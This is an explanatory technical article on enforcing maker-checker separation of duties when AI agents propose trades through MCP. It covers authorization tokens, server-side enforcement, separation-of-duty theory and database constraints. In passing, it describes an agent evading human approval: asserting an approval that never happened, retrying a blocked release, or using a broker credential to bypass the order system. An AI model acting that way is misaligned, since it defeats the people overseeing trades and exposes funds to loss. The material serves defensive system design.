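# Separation of duties for AI-assisted trading: enforcing distinct approvers at the API rather than the user interface

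## How an order proposed by an AI agent reaches the market

Separation of duties is the rule that no one may carry a sensitive transaction from proposal to completion alone. Banks, brokers and fund managers apply it to payments and trades by having one person, the maker, create the transaction and a different person, the checker, approve or reject it. Some of these firms now also use AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that choose actions and carry them out through tools. These actions can include placing an order. The rule then has to hold when software proposes the order, and the firm has to decide which of its programs will enforce it. That choice depends on the order's route, because several programs handle the order on its way to an exchange and they do not all receive the same information about who sent it.

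### The order

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of a security on stated terms. Suppose Ana, the portfolio manager who decides what a fund holds, asks her firm's AI agent to reduce the fund's holding in one company. The agent proposes selling 200,000 shares at a limit price of $42.00. A limit price is the lowest price at which a sell order can be filled, or the highest for a buy order. If buyers offer only $41.90, the order stays unfilled.

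The notional value of an order is its quantity multiplied by a price, here 200,000 × $42.00 = $8.4 million. Ana's firm has a house rule that any order above $5 million needs approval from someone other than its maker. Her colleague Ben has the authority to approve this one. At $42.00, the rule applies to orders of 119,048 shares or more.

The limit on a sale is a minimum price, so the order would bring in at least $8.4 million if all of it trades. At an average price of $43.00, it would bring in $8.6 million. A firm with a threshold therefore has to write down which price the threshold uses. Ana's firm uses the limit price, which is part of the order and does not change with the market. An order without a limit would need another price, such as that of the last trade.

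### Screens, requests and credentials

The firm keeps its orders in an order management system (OMS), the software that records, checks and releases them. A-Team Insight's *The Great Convergence* distinguishes the OMS from the execution management system, which routes orders to markets in real time, and describes how vendors are merging the two. Ana normally uses the OMS through a user interface, an order form with boxes for the share, quantity and price, and a "Send" button.

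When Ana clicks the button on the order form, the program on her computer sends the form's contents as a request to the OMS server, which records and releases orders. The set of requests that a server accepts from other software is its API (application programming interface). A script, a spreadsheet macro or an AI agent can send the same request as Ana's form.

The server identifies the sender of a request by a credential, which is a secret or token. It cannot determine from the request who is at the keyboard. When Ana logs in, the server gives her program a token, and the program attaches it to each request until she logs out or the token expires. Firms create service accounts for programs that run unattended, and each account has its own secret and permissions. Ana, Ben and a service account are all principals, meaning identities the server can recognise and apply rules to.

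### How the agent connects

An agent needs a way to turn "sell 200,000 shares" into a request that the OMS accepts. Many firms now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving agents tools. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and the current version is dated 28 July 2026 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). It appeals to software makers because they can build one connector that works with every compatible AI application. That connector can be small. In MQL5's tutorial *How to connect AI agents to MetaTrader 5 via MCP*, a Python wrapper presents the trading program's existing functions to the agent as named tools, without changing the program itself.

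Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application where the person uses the model, such as a chat window on Ana's screen. It runs one or more clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. The MCP server provides the tools. At Ana's firm, the MCP server is part of the OMS, and the agent could come from the firm's own developers or from a supplier. SimCorp's platform for investment managers accepts both kinds of agent, according to A-Team Insight's *SimCorp Launches Agent Launchpad to Orchestrate AI Ecosystem*.

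The exchange between client and server is short. The client first asks for the list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description and the fields it expects. The client passes the list to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the call, and the server carries it out and returns a result for the model to read. For Ana's order the call could look like this, with invented names for the tool and its fields:

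```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "propose_order",
    "arguments": {
      "side": "sell",
      "symbol": "XYZ",
      "quantity": 200000,
      "limit_price": "42.00"
    }
  }
}
```

The model writes everything under "arguments". If the tool had a field for the requester's name, the model would fill that in too, and the server would have no reason to trust it. The server has to take the sender's identity from the credential, which travels outside the call, in a header of the web request.

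Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client attaches an access token to every request, and the server must check that the token is valid and was issued for that server. The server returns a 401 error if the token is missing or expired, and a 403 error if a valid token has too few permissions. Permissions are grouped into named scopes, so a firm could create one scope for proposing orders and another for approving them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's token covers, in which case an agent with only the proposing scope would never see an approval tool. But authorisation is optional in MCP, and a server can follow the protocol without requiring a token. A trading system's use of MCP is therefore no evidence that it identifies its callers.

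The token can represent either a user or a program. In the standard procedure, a browser window opens, Ana logs in and agrees, and the client receives a token that lets it act on her behalf. The OMS will then record the order as Ana's. Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* describes an optional extension for programs that run with no user present. The program identifies itself with a client ID and a secret, or with a statement signed with a private key, and receives a token that represents the program. According to the same page, a leaked secret lets an attacker pose as the program until somebody replaces the secret. Another Model Context Protocol extension lets employees reach MCP servers through their employer's central login system. Neither extension is active by default.

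Several trading products let the agent use a person's existing access. Your Bourse, which supplies software to brokers, connects assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT to its trade server with existing user credentials, according to A-Team Insight's *Your Bourse Releases MCP for Trade Server to Automate Brokerage Operations*. Quod Financial's *QuodIQ Trader*, an order management product still in development, also applies the user's existing permissions. On cTrader, the user copies a token from the settings page and pastes it into the agent, according to a press release in The Thaiger's *cTrader launches official MCP servers for AI-powered trading*.

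Suppose Ana's firm has taken the second route and given the agent its own service account. The OMS receives a token that identifies the agent, and the chat application adds Ana's name as the person who asked. The order record then holds two names on the proposing side: the agent's, which is authenticated by the token, and Ana's, which is only reported by the chat application. The firm has to decide which of them is the maker under the house rule.

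If a firm runs its MCP server as a separate program in front of the OMS, the MCP server has to pass each order on to the OMS. MCP servers are allowed to accept only tokens meant for them, and an OMS with the same policy will reject a token meant for the MCP server, so the MCP server needs its own credential for the OMS. If that credential is a single service account, every order reaches the OMS under that account's name unless the firm builds a way to pass on the requester's identity.

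### From the order management system to the exchange

Once the OMS has recorded the proposal, the order still has to pass Ben, the firm's automatic checks and a broker.

| Step | Program that acts | Credential it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks for a smaller holding | Chat application (the MCP host) | Ana's login |
| The agent proposes the sale | MCP client inside the chat application | Token of the agent's service account |
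| Ben approves or rejects | Approval screen on Ben's computer | Ben's login |
| Pre-trade controls run | OMS server | None; the check runs inside the server |
| The firm sends the order to its broker | OMS or execution management system | The firm's credentials with the broker |
| The broker sends the order to the exchange | Broker's trading system | The broker's credentials with the exchange |

The order appears in a queue on Ben's screen. He reads the share, the quantity, the limit and any reason the agent attached, then clicks "Approve" or "Reject". His click sends the OMS a request, as Ana's would, and the request carries his token. The server can therefore compare the principal who approves the order with the one who proposed it.

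Each firm chooses how many orders should wait for a person. *The Buy-side Trading Desk of the Future*, a paper that the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) commissioned from the trade publisher A-Team Group, describes agents as a layer on top of existing order systems. A trader types "buy $50m USDMXN spot, minimise market impact", and the agent picks the method and venue and fills in the structured order. The firm sets the level of human involvement by instrument, size and market conditions, and can "loosen the reins" as its managers grow comfortable. Ana's $5 million threshold is one such setting, based only on size.

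LSEG sells the software that such agents would run on, so its paper is better evidence of what vendors are designing than of what trading desks do. Even that paper includes a conference poll in which two-thirds of practitioners said AI would never fully take over core trading functions. *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) found that traders agreed, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. But MCT, a mortgage technology company, announced in May 2026 that its agent had executed a trade in mortgage securities within limits set by the client, though only the company has reported this. Retail brokers have moved faster, and an agent can already buy and sell shares on its own at Robinhood, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

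Pre-trade controls are automatic tests that an order must pass before it leaves the firm. One might compare the quantity with the fund's holding, so that nobody sells shares the fund does not have. Another might compare the limit price with the current market price, to catch a $42.00 order that somebody typed as $4.20. An order that fails a test may trigger a hard block, which the trader cannot override, or a soft block, which is a warning the trader can click past. The law requires some of these tests, and firms add others. None of them checks whether a second person approved the trade, so an order can pass them all when only one person has seen it.

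The order then goes from the firm to a broker. Most institutional systems send it in FIX, a message format that, according to LSEG, Salomon Brothers and Fidelity developed in the 1990s for share orders and other markets later adopted. The OMS sends a NewOrderSingle message, and the broker replies with ExecutionReport messages as the order trades. Trading Technologies, for example, takes FIX orders from a client's own order system and passes them to the exchanges it connects to. A FIX connection joins two firms, and its login identifies the sending firm's system. A message can include a trader's name in an extra field, but the broker cannot independently check whether Ben approved the order.

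Brokers run their own checks on incoming orders. In an interview with A-Team Insight about agents at the retail broker Axiory, d'Ambrosio said that margin controls and account-level leverage limits apply whether the user comes through an ordinary platform or an AI agent. Those limits protect the broker against a client who cannot pay. The $5 million rule is internal to Ana's firm, and neither the broker nor the exchange is obliged to apply it, so the firm has to enforce it before the OMS releases the order.

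### Two places where the rule could sit

That leaves two programs inside the firm that could enforce the approval rule. The first is the chat application on Ana's screen. It multiplies 200,000 by $42.00, finds that the result exceeds $5 million, and holds the order with a notice that Ben must approve it. After Ben approves, the application sends the order to the OMS. In this arrangement the OMS has no approval rule, so it releases any well-formed order with a valid token once the pre-trade controls pass.

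In the second arrangement the rule sits in the OMS server. The chat application may still show Ana a notice, as a courtesy, but the server does its own multiplication on every order that arrives and keeps large ones in a waiting state. It releases an order only if this condition holds:

```
quantity × limit price ≤ $5,000,000
or
(an approval exists for this order
 and the approver is on the list of approvers
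 and the approver is not the maker)
```

The server takes the approver's identity from the token on the approval request, and the maker's identity from the order record.

The MCP specification's guidance on tools recommends that applications show the user a confirmation prompt before sensitive operations and display the contents of a call before sending it. It requires servers to implement proper access controls. The recommendations use "should", which lets a developer set them aside for good reason, while the requirement uses "must", which a developer has to meet to conform to the specification. The recommended prompt goes to whoever is using the application. At Ana's firm that is Ana, so the prompt gives her a chance to catch a mistake by the agent, but it involves Ben only if the developers add him.

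If the chat application enforces the rule, the call doesn't leave Ana's computer until Ben has agreed. If the server enforces it, the call goes through and the server returns a result, such as an order number and the status "awaiting approval", which the agent can relay to Ana. If the agent then tries to release the order itself, the server returns an error. Model Context Protocol recommends that clients pass such errors to the model so that it can correct its request and try again, and the server has to apply the same condition to the retry.

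## What separation of duties is and what a second person adds

Only the last line of the server's condition for releasing a large order, which requires that the approver is not the maker, is separation of duties. The rule applies to each order separately, so Ben can propose a trade tomorrow and Ana can approve it if she is on the list of approvers. The rule is about people, but a server identifies only principals, such as logins. Simon and Zurko (1997) point out in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* that a system therefore has to separate users and not just principals. Suppose Ana has her ordinary login and a second one for testing. If she proposes a trade with one and approves it with the other, the server receives two different names, but one person has done both jobs. The firm therefore needs a record of which logins belong to the same person, and the server has to use that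 record to check that the maker and approver are different people.

Separation of duties is older than computers. Botha and Eloff's *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments* gives the cheque that needs two signatures as the traditional example. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, traces the idea's first appearance in computer security to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which called it "separation of privilege". Saltzer and Schroeder credited the computer scientist Roger Needham with observing that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. In 1987 Clark and Wilson, comparing commercial with military security, named separation of duties as one of two main defences against fraud and error. The other was the well-formed transaction, a procedure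 that keeps a system's records consistent.

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US standards institute NIST, includes separation of duties as control AC-5. According to the copy in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, an organisation must document which duties need separation and then define access permissions that support it. AC-5 doesn't specify which duties to separate, so a firm has to decide for itself whether trades need a maker and a checker.

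### Static, dynamic and history-based rules

In the static variant, nobody may hold both roles. If Ana is a maker and Ben is a checker, Ben can never enter an order. Sybase's database software offers this as exclusion by "membership", with the example of a firm that does not want one user to be both "payment_requestor" and "payment_approver". The system checks for conflicting roles when an administrator assigns a role, so it does not have to look at individual orders afterwards.

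Offices rarely work that way. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, a 1990 conference paper by Nash and Poland, describes a purchasing department where clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. When invoices pile up, an officer with time to spare enters some, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one, but an officer never verifies an invoice he entered himself. A static rule bans the harmless cases along with the dangerous one. At Ana's firm, it would stop Ben from proposing a trade while Ana is on holiday, even if a third colleague were free to approve it.

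The static variant also has a gap because, as Li and colleagues point out, a person can hold the two permissions one after the other. Suppose Ana proposes her sale on Monday, and on Tuesday, while the order is still waiting, the firm promotes her to checker and removes her maker role. She has never held both roles at once, but she can now approve her own order. The firm can close the gap by cancelling a person's waiting orders whenever their role changes, or by recording who proposed each order.

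The dynamic variant uses that record to let a person hold both roles but not use both on the same order. Nash and Poland let a user act on an item if the user has permission for that type of action and has taken no other action on that item. They suggest storing the names on the item, with one field for each type of action, so Ana's order would have a proposer field and an approver field. When an approval request arrives, the server checks that the sender has permission to approve orders, that the approver field is empty, and that the sender's name is not in the proposer field.

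Some products and standards use "dynamic" for a weaker rule, under which a user may hold two roles but not have both active at once. Li and colleagues show why this does not separate duties. Ana could log in as a maker, propose the sale, log out, then log in again as a checker and approve it. She would complete the trade alone without ever having both roles active. A firm that reads "dynamic separation of duties" in a product description should therefore ask whether the software compares names on each order or only roles within a session.

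Nash and Poland's rule can also be too strict. If Ana may take only one action on an order, she can't withdraw an order she proposed, even though withdrawing it harms nobody. Simon and Zurko address this with a history-based rule. The server records who took which action on which order, and refuses a request only if it would let one person perform every action in the task. The server can also use this record to ensure that no approval counts before the order exists, while letting two required approvals arrive in either sequence.

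The firm has to define "the task" carefully. Suppose it lists propose, approve and release as the task's three actions. If Ben releases the order, Ana can both propose and approve it, because the history-based rule as Simon and Zurko word it only forbids one person from performing every action. To prevent this, the firm has to define the task as the pair "propose and approve".

### Requiring at least k people

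Larger tasks may need more than two people. Li and colleagues write such a requirement as a set of permissions and a number k. It holds if no group of k − 1 people has all the permissions between them. For Ana's firm it would be:

```
ssod({propose, approve}, 2)
```

With k = 2, a group of k − 1 is one person, so nobody may have both permissions. Now suppose the firm also wants a risk officer to sign off on orders above $50 million, and wants three people involved:

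```
ssod({propose, approve, sign off risk}, 3)
```

If Ana may propose and Ben may do the other two, no one person has all three permissions, but Ana and Ben together do. The firm therefore meets the two-person requirement but not the three-person one. These formulas describe the static variant. A server that records names can apply the same count to each order by requiring three different names on it.

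Requiring a minimum number of people doesn't determine which steps must be done by different people. Clark and Wilson's example was a purchase with four steps: ordering the goods, matching the invoice to the order, confirming delivery and authorising payment. Li and colleagues suggest that a firm might accept three people for the four steps, with a separate rule that whoever orders the goods may not authorise the payment.

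Checking such a requirement becomes harder as k grows. For k = 2, a program can check each person's permissions separately. For k = 3, it has to check every pair of people, and a firm with 40 users has 780 pairs. Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Most software therefore uses a simpler check and lets an administrator declare two roles mutually exclusive. This check fails if a third role, such as head of trading, includes both permissions. It can also fail across systems. Ana might be only a maker in the OMS and still be able to approve orders in the execution management system. The discussion of AC-5 in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* therefore recommends considering all of an organisation's systems together.

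### How it differs from confirmation, least privilege and audit

A confirmation box may help Ana notice that she typed 200,000 when she meant 20,000. If she misread a report and believes 200,000 is right, she sees the number she expects and clicks again. The box also won't stop her if she means to defraud the fund.

Least privilege is the principle that each user and program should have only the permissions its job needs. A firm can follow it and still break separation of duties. If Ana's job includes both proposing and approving trades, she needs both permissions. A firm can also separate maker from checker on every order while breaking least privilege, for example by letting Ben approve trades for every fund when he works for only one.

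An audit examines trades after they have happened. Suppose Ana sold 200,000 shares when she should have sold 20,000, and an auditor finds the mistake the next morning. The firm must buy back 180,000 shares, and it loses $180,000 for every dollar the price has risen. An approver checks the order before it is sent, when rejecting it costs almost nothing. Firms still need audits, because approvers make mistakes and some orders are too small to need approval. Under AC-5's guidance, the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions. Otherwise, one administrator could give himself permission to approve trades and then delete the record of it.

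### The argument from error

The case for a second person as a protection against mistakes has four premises:

1. Makers sometimes propose orders that are wrong.
2. The checker knows enough to recognise a wrong order.
3. The checker notices at least some of the errors that the maker overlooked.
4. The order cannot leave the firm until the checker has decided.

If all four hold, fewer wrong orders reach the market. The fourth depends on the server checking every request, which is called complete mediation. The second depends on Ben being able to judge the trade. NIST's control on changes to computer systems, which myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* reproduces, requires two people with the skills to judge whether a change is correct. Ben needs the same kind of skill for trades, and the firm must also show him the relevant information, such as the fund's holding and Ana's reason for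 selling.

Pre-trade controls already do part of this work faster than Ben can. But Clark and Wilson argued that computers normally have no sensors for the outside world, so a system cannot directly check whether its records match reality. A firm checks this indirectly by dividing the work among different people. The OMS can verify that 200,000 × $42.00 is $8.4 million. If Ana is selling because the fund's investors asked for their money back, though, the OMS can't verify that they did unless somebody has entered the fact correctly, whereas Ben can phone and ask.

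The third premise determines how much protection the firm gets, and simple arithmetic shows how. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from any trading desk. Suppose 1 order in 1,000 is wrong when Ana proposes it, and Ben misses 1 error in 10. If his misses have nothing to do with the cause of her errors, the share of orders that are wrong and get through is:

```
1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000
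```

Now suppose that 30% of the errors have a cause that affects both of them. Ana and Ben may read the same holdings report, for example, and the report may be wrong. Ben misses all of these errors and 1 in 10 of the rest:

```
1/1,000 × (0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 3.7/10,000
```

Nearly four times as many wrong orders get through, although Ben is just as careful as before. The table shows the result for 100,000 orders, 100 of them wrong, and three ways the firm might try to improve it.

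| Arrangement | Errors with a shared cause that get through | Other errors that get through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| One checker, no shared causes | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| One checker, 30% of errors have a shared cause | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| The same, but the checker misses only 1 in 20 of the others | 30 | 3.5 | 33.5 |
| The same as the 37 case, with a second checker who reads the same report | 30 | 0.7 | 30.7 |
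| One checker, shared causes cut to 15% | 15 | 8.5 | 23.5 |

Using a more careful checker or adding another one helps little, because neither catches the 30 errors with a shared cause. Giving Ben a different source for the fund's holdings helps more. The same is true when one AI model checks another that makes similar mistakes.

The table leaves out correct orders that Ben rejects by mistake. If he wrongly rejects 1 in 100, he holds up 999 of the 99,900 correct orders while stopping 63 wrong ones, or 90 if there are no shared causes. That can still be worthwhile for large orders, though it may not be for small ones, because a mistaken rejection may lead only to a phone call, while a mistaken sale of $8.4 million may cost far more.

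### The argument from fraud

Simon and Zurko use purchase orders to explain how separation of duties guards against fraud. An employee who can both create and approve an order can invent one and pocket the money. If different people must do the two steps, they would have to conspire to commit the fraud, and a conspiracy is more likely to be discovered.

Suppose Ana privately owns shares in a small company and wants the fund to buy more, which would push up the price. If she could act alone, she would only have to place the order. Under the house rule, she has to recruit Ben or deceive him. If she tries to recruit him, he may refuse and report her. If he agrees, she has to share the profit and trust him to keep quiet. To deceive him, she needs a reason for the trade that still seems sound after he questions her. Either way, a second person knows about the order before it is sent. This assumes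 Ben is free to say no. If Ana decides his bonus, he may approve a trade he doubts.

The error figures do not apply to fraud. Ben may catch nine accidental mistakes out of ten, but a dishonest maker chooses which orders to send him and can learn what he overlooks. She can also keep each order below the threshold that requires approval.

Needham's observation about two keys, which Li and colleagues quote, covers both arguments: "No single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient". This holds if each key holder decides separately, but a single forged report is sufficient if it convinces both Ana and Ben.

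### Collusion, delay and reliance

Two people who cooperate can still commit fraud under separation of duties, but a firm can make an accomplice harder to use. NIST's guidance on dual authorisation, in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, suggests rotating the duty, and Clark and Wilson proposed choosing the people at random. Suppose Ana's firm has five possible checkers, one of them her accomplice, and the server picks one at random for each order. Her fraudulent order then has a four in five chance of reaching an honest checker. But if she can withdraw and resubmit the order, she will reach her accomplice in five attempts on average. The server should therefore send a resubmitted order to the same checker.

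Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a hand-held device that banks used to authorise payment instructions and that made collusion harder. It recognised up to twelve authorising officers, split into a Green and a Yellow team. Each day managers activated one or two officers from each team, and every instruction needed approval from one officer on each. Two conspirators on the same team could not approve an instruction by themselves, and conspirators on different teams had to wait for a day when both were active. Several thousand units were in use by 1990, and auditors accepted them. But the manufacturer suggested that in small branches a manager could take a second identity as an authorising officer. The same person could then help choose the day's officers and be one of them, so the branch had to rely on other controls to detect abuse.

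Delay is a more ordinary drawback. Suppose Ben is at lunch for half an hour and the highest price buyers offer falls from $42.00 to $41.70. Ana's order can no longer trade at its limit, and if she lowers the limit to $41.70, the fund receives $60,000 less. The price could equally have risen, so the delay matters most when she is selling on news that others are about to act on. In its guidance, NIST tells organisations to weigh this risk where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The guidance does not mention markets, but a fund that has to sell quickly faces a similar choice.

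Nash and Poland warn that if the rules make staff wait for a colleague who is at lunch, staff will borrow passwords. The server then records two names when only one person has acted, which is worse than an open exception because the record is false. Their remedy is to let another authorised person repeat the original step and take responsibility for it. For example, Ana may propose and approve trades, while her colleague Carl may only propose them. If Ana has proposed a sale, Carl can propose it again under his own name and Ana can approve it. Two people are still involved, but the trade was Ana's idea, so the protection now depends on Carl examining it before he proposes it.

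Adding a second person can also make both people less careful. Ana may check less because she knows Ben will review the order, and Ben may review it less closely because he trusts her. Suppose that, in the illustrative figures, her errors double to 2 in 1,000 and his misses rise from 10% to 30%. Then 6 wrong orders in 10,000 get through. That is six times the number in the simple calculation, but still fewer than the 10 in 10,000 Ana would let through if she worked carefully alone. If Ben missed more than half of her doubled errors, more wrong orders would get through than if she had worked carefully alone.

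Under NIST's guidance on system changes, both people are accountable for the result. The banks that used the RGL250 made the checkers responsible. Clerks typed in payments without giving their names, and the authorising officers answered individually for the accuracy of what the clerks had typed. This gives the checker a strong reason to look closely but the maker less reason to be careful, so it suits routine data entry better than a decision to sell $8.4 million of shares.

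## Why the server must enforce the rule

On an ordinary day Ana's order waits for Ben whether the chat application or the OMS server holds it. The case for the server comes from the other programs that can send an order, and from people who would rather not wait. It has four premises:

1. An approval rule holds only if every route to the market passes through the check.
2. The screen is one route among several.
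3. Whoever sends a request controls the program that sends it.
4. An AI agent usually calls the API and never loads the screen.

If these are true, the check has to run at a point that every route passes through and that the people sending orders do not control. At Ana's firm, that point is the OMS server.

Suppose four programs at the firm can send orders: the order form, the chat application, a colleague's spreadsheet macro, and a nightly program that sells shares to pay departing investors. A rule in the chat application covers only that program. The developers could copy it into the other three, but they would have to edit all four copies when the firm lowers the threshold to $3 million, and a fifth program would have no rule until somebody remembered to add it. A large order could go out with only one person's approval even if everyone acted honestly.

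A dishonest maker can also change the program on her own computer. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a US non-profit's catalogue of software weaknesses, covers servers that rely on the client to protect them. In one example, a server accepts one command to log in and another to change an address. The client sends the second only after the first has succeeded, and the server relies on that order instead of checking the login itself. Anyone who edits the client to skip the login can change somebody else's address. A chat application that holds large orders until Ben agrees has the same flaw, with Ben's approval in place of the login.

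MITRE recommends repeating every client-side check on the server, but it still considers the client-side checks useful because they give users quick feedback and can help detect attacks. If the server receives an order that the chat application should have stopped, the order may have bypassed the application.

The weakness turns up regularly in professional software. GCVE's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 285 vulnerabilities. One of them, in the industrial product RUGGEDCOM CROSSBOW, could let a logged-in user with minimal privileges schedule unauthorised operations on devices. The count doesn't show how common the weakness is in trading systems, because nobody knows how many systems were examined.

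Agents widen the gap. Developers who use AI coding tools are used to a prompt that asks permission before a risky step, but that prompt comes from the program running the agent. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* point out that no such prompt appears when a developer's own pipeline calls an outside API. If the pipeline runs overnight, nobody is there to answer a prompt anyway. Agent platforms do offer confirmation steps. According to AWS, an agent on Amazon Bedrock Agents can pause before a chosen function and return the function's name and parameters to the calling application, which asks the user yes or no. But an OMS downstream receives only the resulting call.

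### The reference monitor and complete mediation

In 1972 James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt to use data against what the user is allowed to do. Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. A check in the chat application fails the first two requirements, because Ana can alter it and the spreadsheet macro never runs it. A check in the server can meet all three, depending on how the developers write it.

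In their 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder called the requirement that the mechanism run on every access "complete mediation." They added that the system needs a reliable way to identify who sent each request, and they were wary of programs that save time by remembering an earlier answer. Suppose Ben logs in as a checker at 9:00, and at 11:00 the firm moves him to another team and removes the role. If the server still relies on the role it looked up at login, he can approve Ana's order at 11:30. To prevent this, the server has to look up his role when the approval arrives.

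The same paper recommended fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses a request unless it finds a reason to allow it. This affects how developers should word the $5 million rule. Suppose an order arrives without a price, so the server cannot calculate its notional value. If the rule is "hold the order when its value is above $5 million", the test is false in many programming languages and the server releases the order. If the rule is "release the order only when its value is at most $5 million or someone else has approved it", the server holds the order until someone else approves it.

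### Current guidance on APIs and agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, lists this problem among the ten main API risks. *API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization*, a summary of that entry, describes APIs that rely on the client to call only the functions its user is allowed to use. Attackers work out the address of an administrator's function and call it directly. The summary advises developers to deny all access by default and admit only users in the right group.

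At Ana's firm, function-level authorisation means the server checks whether the sender of an approval holds the checker role. This stops Carl, who may only propose trades, from approving them, but it doesn't stop Ana from approving her own order if she holds both the maker and checker roles. A developer can follow all the advice on function-level authorisation and still not make the server compare the approver with the maker.

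OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, version 1.0, grades its requirements for AI systems from level 1, for every system, to level 3, for the most critical, and recommends at least level 2 for most production systems. OWASP's *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, an April 2026 draft of the chapter on agents, requires at level 1 that the software running an agent block actions such as financial transfers until it has received and verified explicit human approval. At level 2, application logic or a policy engine, never the model, must make every access decision, and must make it anew on every call. The system must also check the agent's permissions and the user's separately, and refuse the action if either lacks permission. If the agent's account can propose trades for every fund but Ana can propose them for only one, the agent can't propose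 trades for another fund on her instruction.

According to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, the final agent chapter still covers human approval, agent identity and authorisation at run time. But the draft asks for "explicit human approval" without requiring the approver to be someone other than the person who instructed the agent. It leaves each organisation to set its own policy on who may approve. Ana could approve her own agent's sale and the system would still meet that requirement, so a firm that wants a maker and a checker has to add the rule itself.

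### The server's procedure

The OMS needs three operations, shown here in simplified form:

```
propose(token, details):
    maker = the principal that the token identifies
    refuse unless maker may propose orders
    if quantity × limit price ≤ $5,000,000:  status = READY
    otherwise:                               status = PENDING
    store details, maker and status
    return the order number and status

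approve(token, order number):
    approver = the principal that the token identifies
    refuse unless approver may approve orders
    in one indivisible step:
        refuse unless status = PENDING
        refuse if approver and maker are the same person
        store approver and set status = READY

release(order number):        (release service only)
    in one indivisible step:
        refuse unless status = READY
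        set status = SENDING
    run the pre-trade controls; stop if one blocks the order
    send the order to the broker
```

The server takes both names from tokens. If the agent's request includes the words "Ben has already approved this", the server can store them as a comment, but they don't change the order's status. The maker recorded on an order also never changes. If Carl corrects a typing error in Ana's order and the server overwrites her name with his, she can approve her own trade. She can also approve it if the server stores only the agent's account as the maker.

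The design of the approval screen can also defeat the comparison. In AWS's described set-up for its workflow service, Step Functions, reviewers use an approval app that holds the credentials for the workflow API. If Ana's firm copied this, every approval would reach the OMS under the app's name, regardless of who clicked. The app is never the maker, so the comparison would always pass. Either the app must forward proof of who clicked, or its own server must make the comparison.

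The indivisible step deals with requests that arrive together. Suppose Ana withdraws her order at the moment Ben approves it. The server handling Ben's request reads "PENDING", another process changes the status to "WITHDRAWN", and the first then writes "READY" over it. The firm sells 200,000 shares that Ana had decided to keep. A database can prevent this by combining the test and the change in one instruction:

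```
UPDATE orders
SET    status = 'READY', approver = :sender
WHERE  id = :order_number
AND    status = 'PENDING'
AND    maker <> :sender
```

The database runs the instruction for one request at a time on any given order and returns the number of rows changed. The approval succeeded if that number is one. If it is zero, either somebody else changed the order first or Ana is trying to approve her own trade, and the server returns an error. In this short version, `maker` and `:sender` have to identify people rather than logins, or Ana could approve her own trade from her test account.

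The release service is a separate program that sends orders to brokers, and no other program or person should have the credential for the broker connection. If the agent had a copy, it could send the order directly to the broker, bypassing the OMS and every check above. The draft AISVS chapter asks developers to keep credentials out of the model's prompt and tool calls so that the model cannot reveal or misuse them. Ana's firm must also look for ways to trade that involve no API. If the broker takes orders from her by telephone or through its own website, she can trade without the OMS, so the firm has to arrange for the broker to accept orders only from the release service.

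### Gateway, order service or database

"The server" usually means several programs, and the firm could put the comparison in any of three places.

| Place | What it can compare | How an order could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, a program in front of the firm's servers that checks incoming requests | The sender's token and the request; the maker only if it looks up the order | A program inside the firm calls the OMS directly |
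| Order service, the part of the OMS that changes order records | The sender's token, the stored maker and the current list of approvers | Another program writes to the order database |
| Database constraint, a condition that every stored order must satisfy | The names that the order service wrote | The order service writes a wrong name, or a database administrator removes the constraint |

A gateway suits checks that need only the token, such as whether it has expired. To enforce separation of duties, it would have to fetch the order first, and the order could change before the approval reached the OMS. The order service has all the facts and can compare them while it holds the record, so the main check belongs there. Keeping the check in one place also helps because, according to MITRE, developers with many communication channels to cover may forget to add a check to one of them.

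A database constraint makes a good second line because it applies to every program that writes an order, including one that a developer adds next year. For Ana's firm it could look like this:

```
maker     NOT NULL
notional  NOT NULL
CHECK (approver <> maker)
CHECK (status NOT IN ('READY', 'SENDING')
       OR notional <= 5000000
       OR approver IS NOT NULL)
```

The two NOT NULL lines matter because a CHECK rejects a row only when its condition is false, and in SQL a comparison with a missing value gives "unknown". This correctly allows a pending order, which has no approver yet. But without those lines, an order with no maker would also pass, and anyone could then approve it. The constraint compares only the names that the order service supplies, so it cannot test whether Ben sent the approval or still holds the checker role.

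### Apache Fineract

Apache Fineract, an open-source banking platform, offers all its functions through one API, on which banks build their own applications for tellers, mobile phones and online customers (Apache Fineract, 2026). A maker-checker rule in the teller application would not cover the others, so the designers put the rule in the API, where a bank can switch it on separately for each action that changes data.

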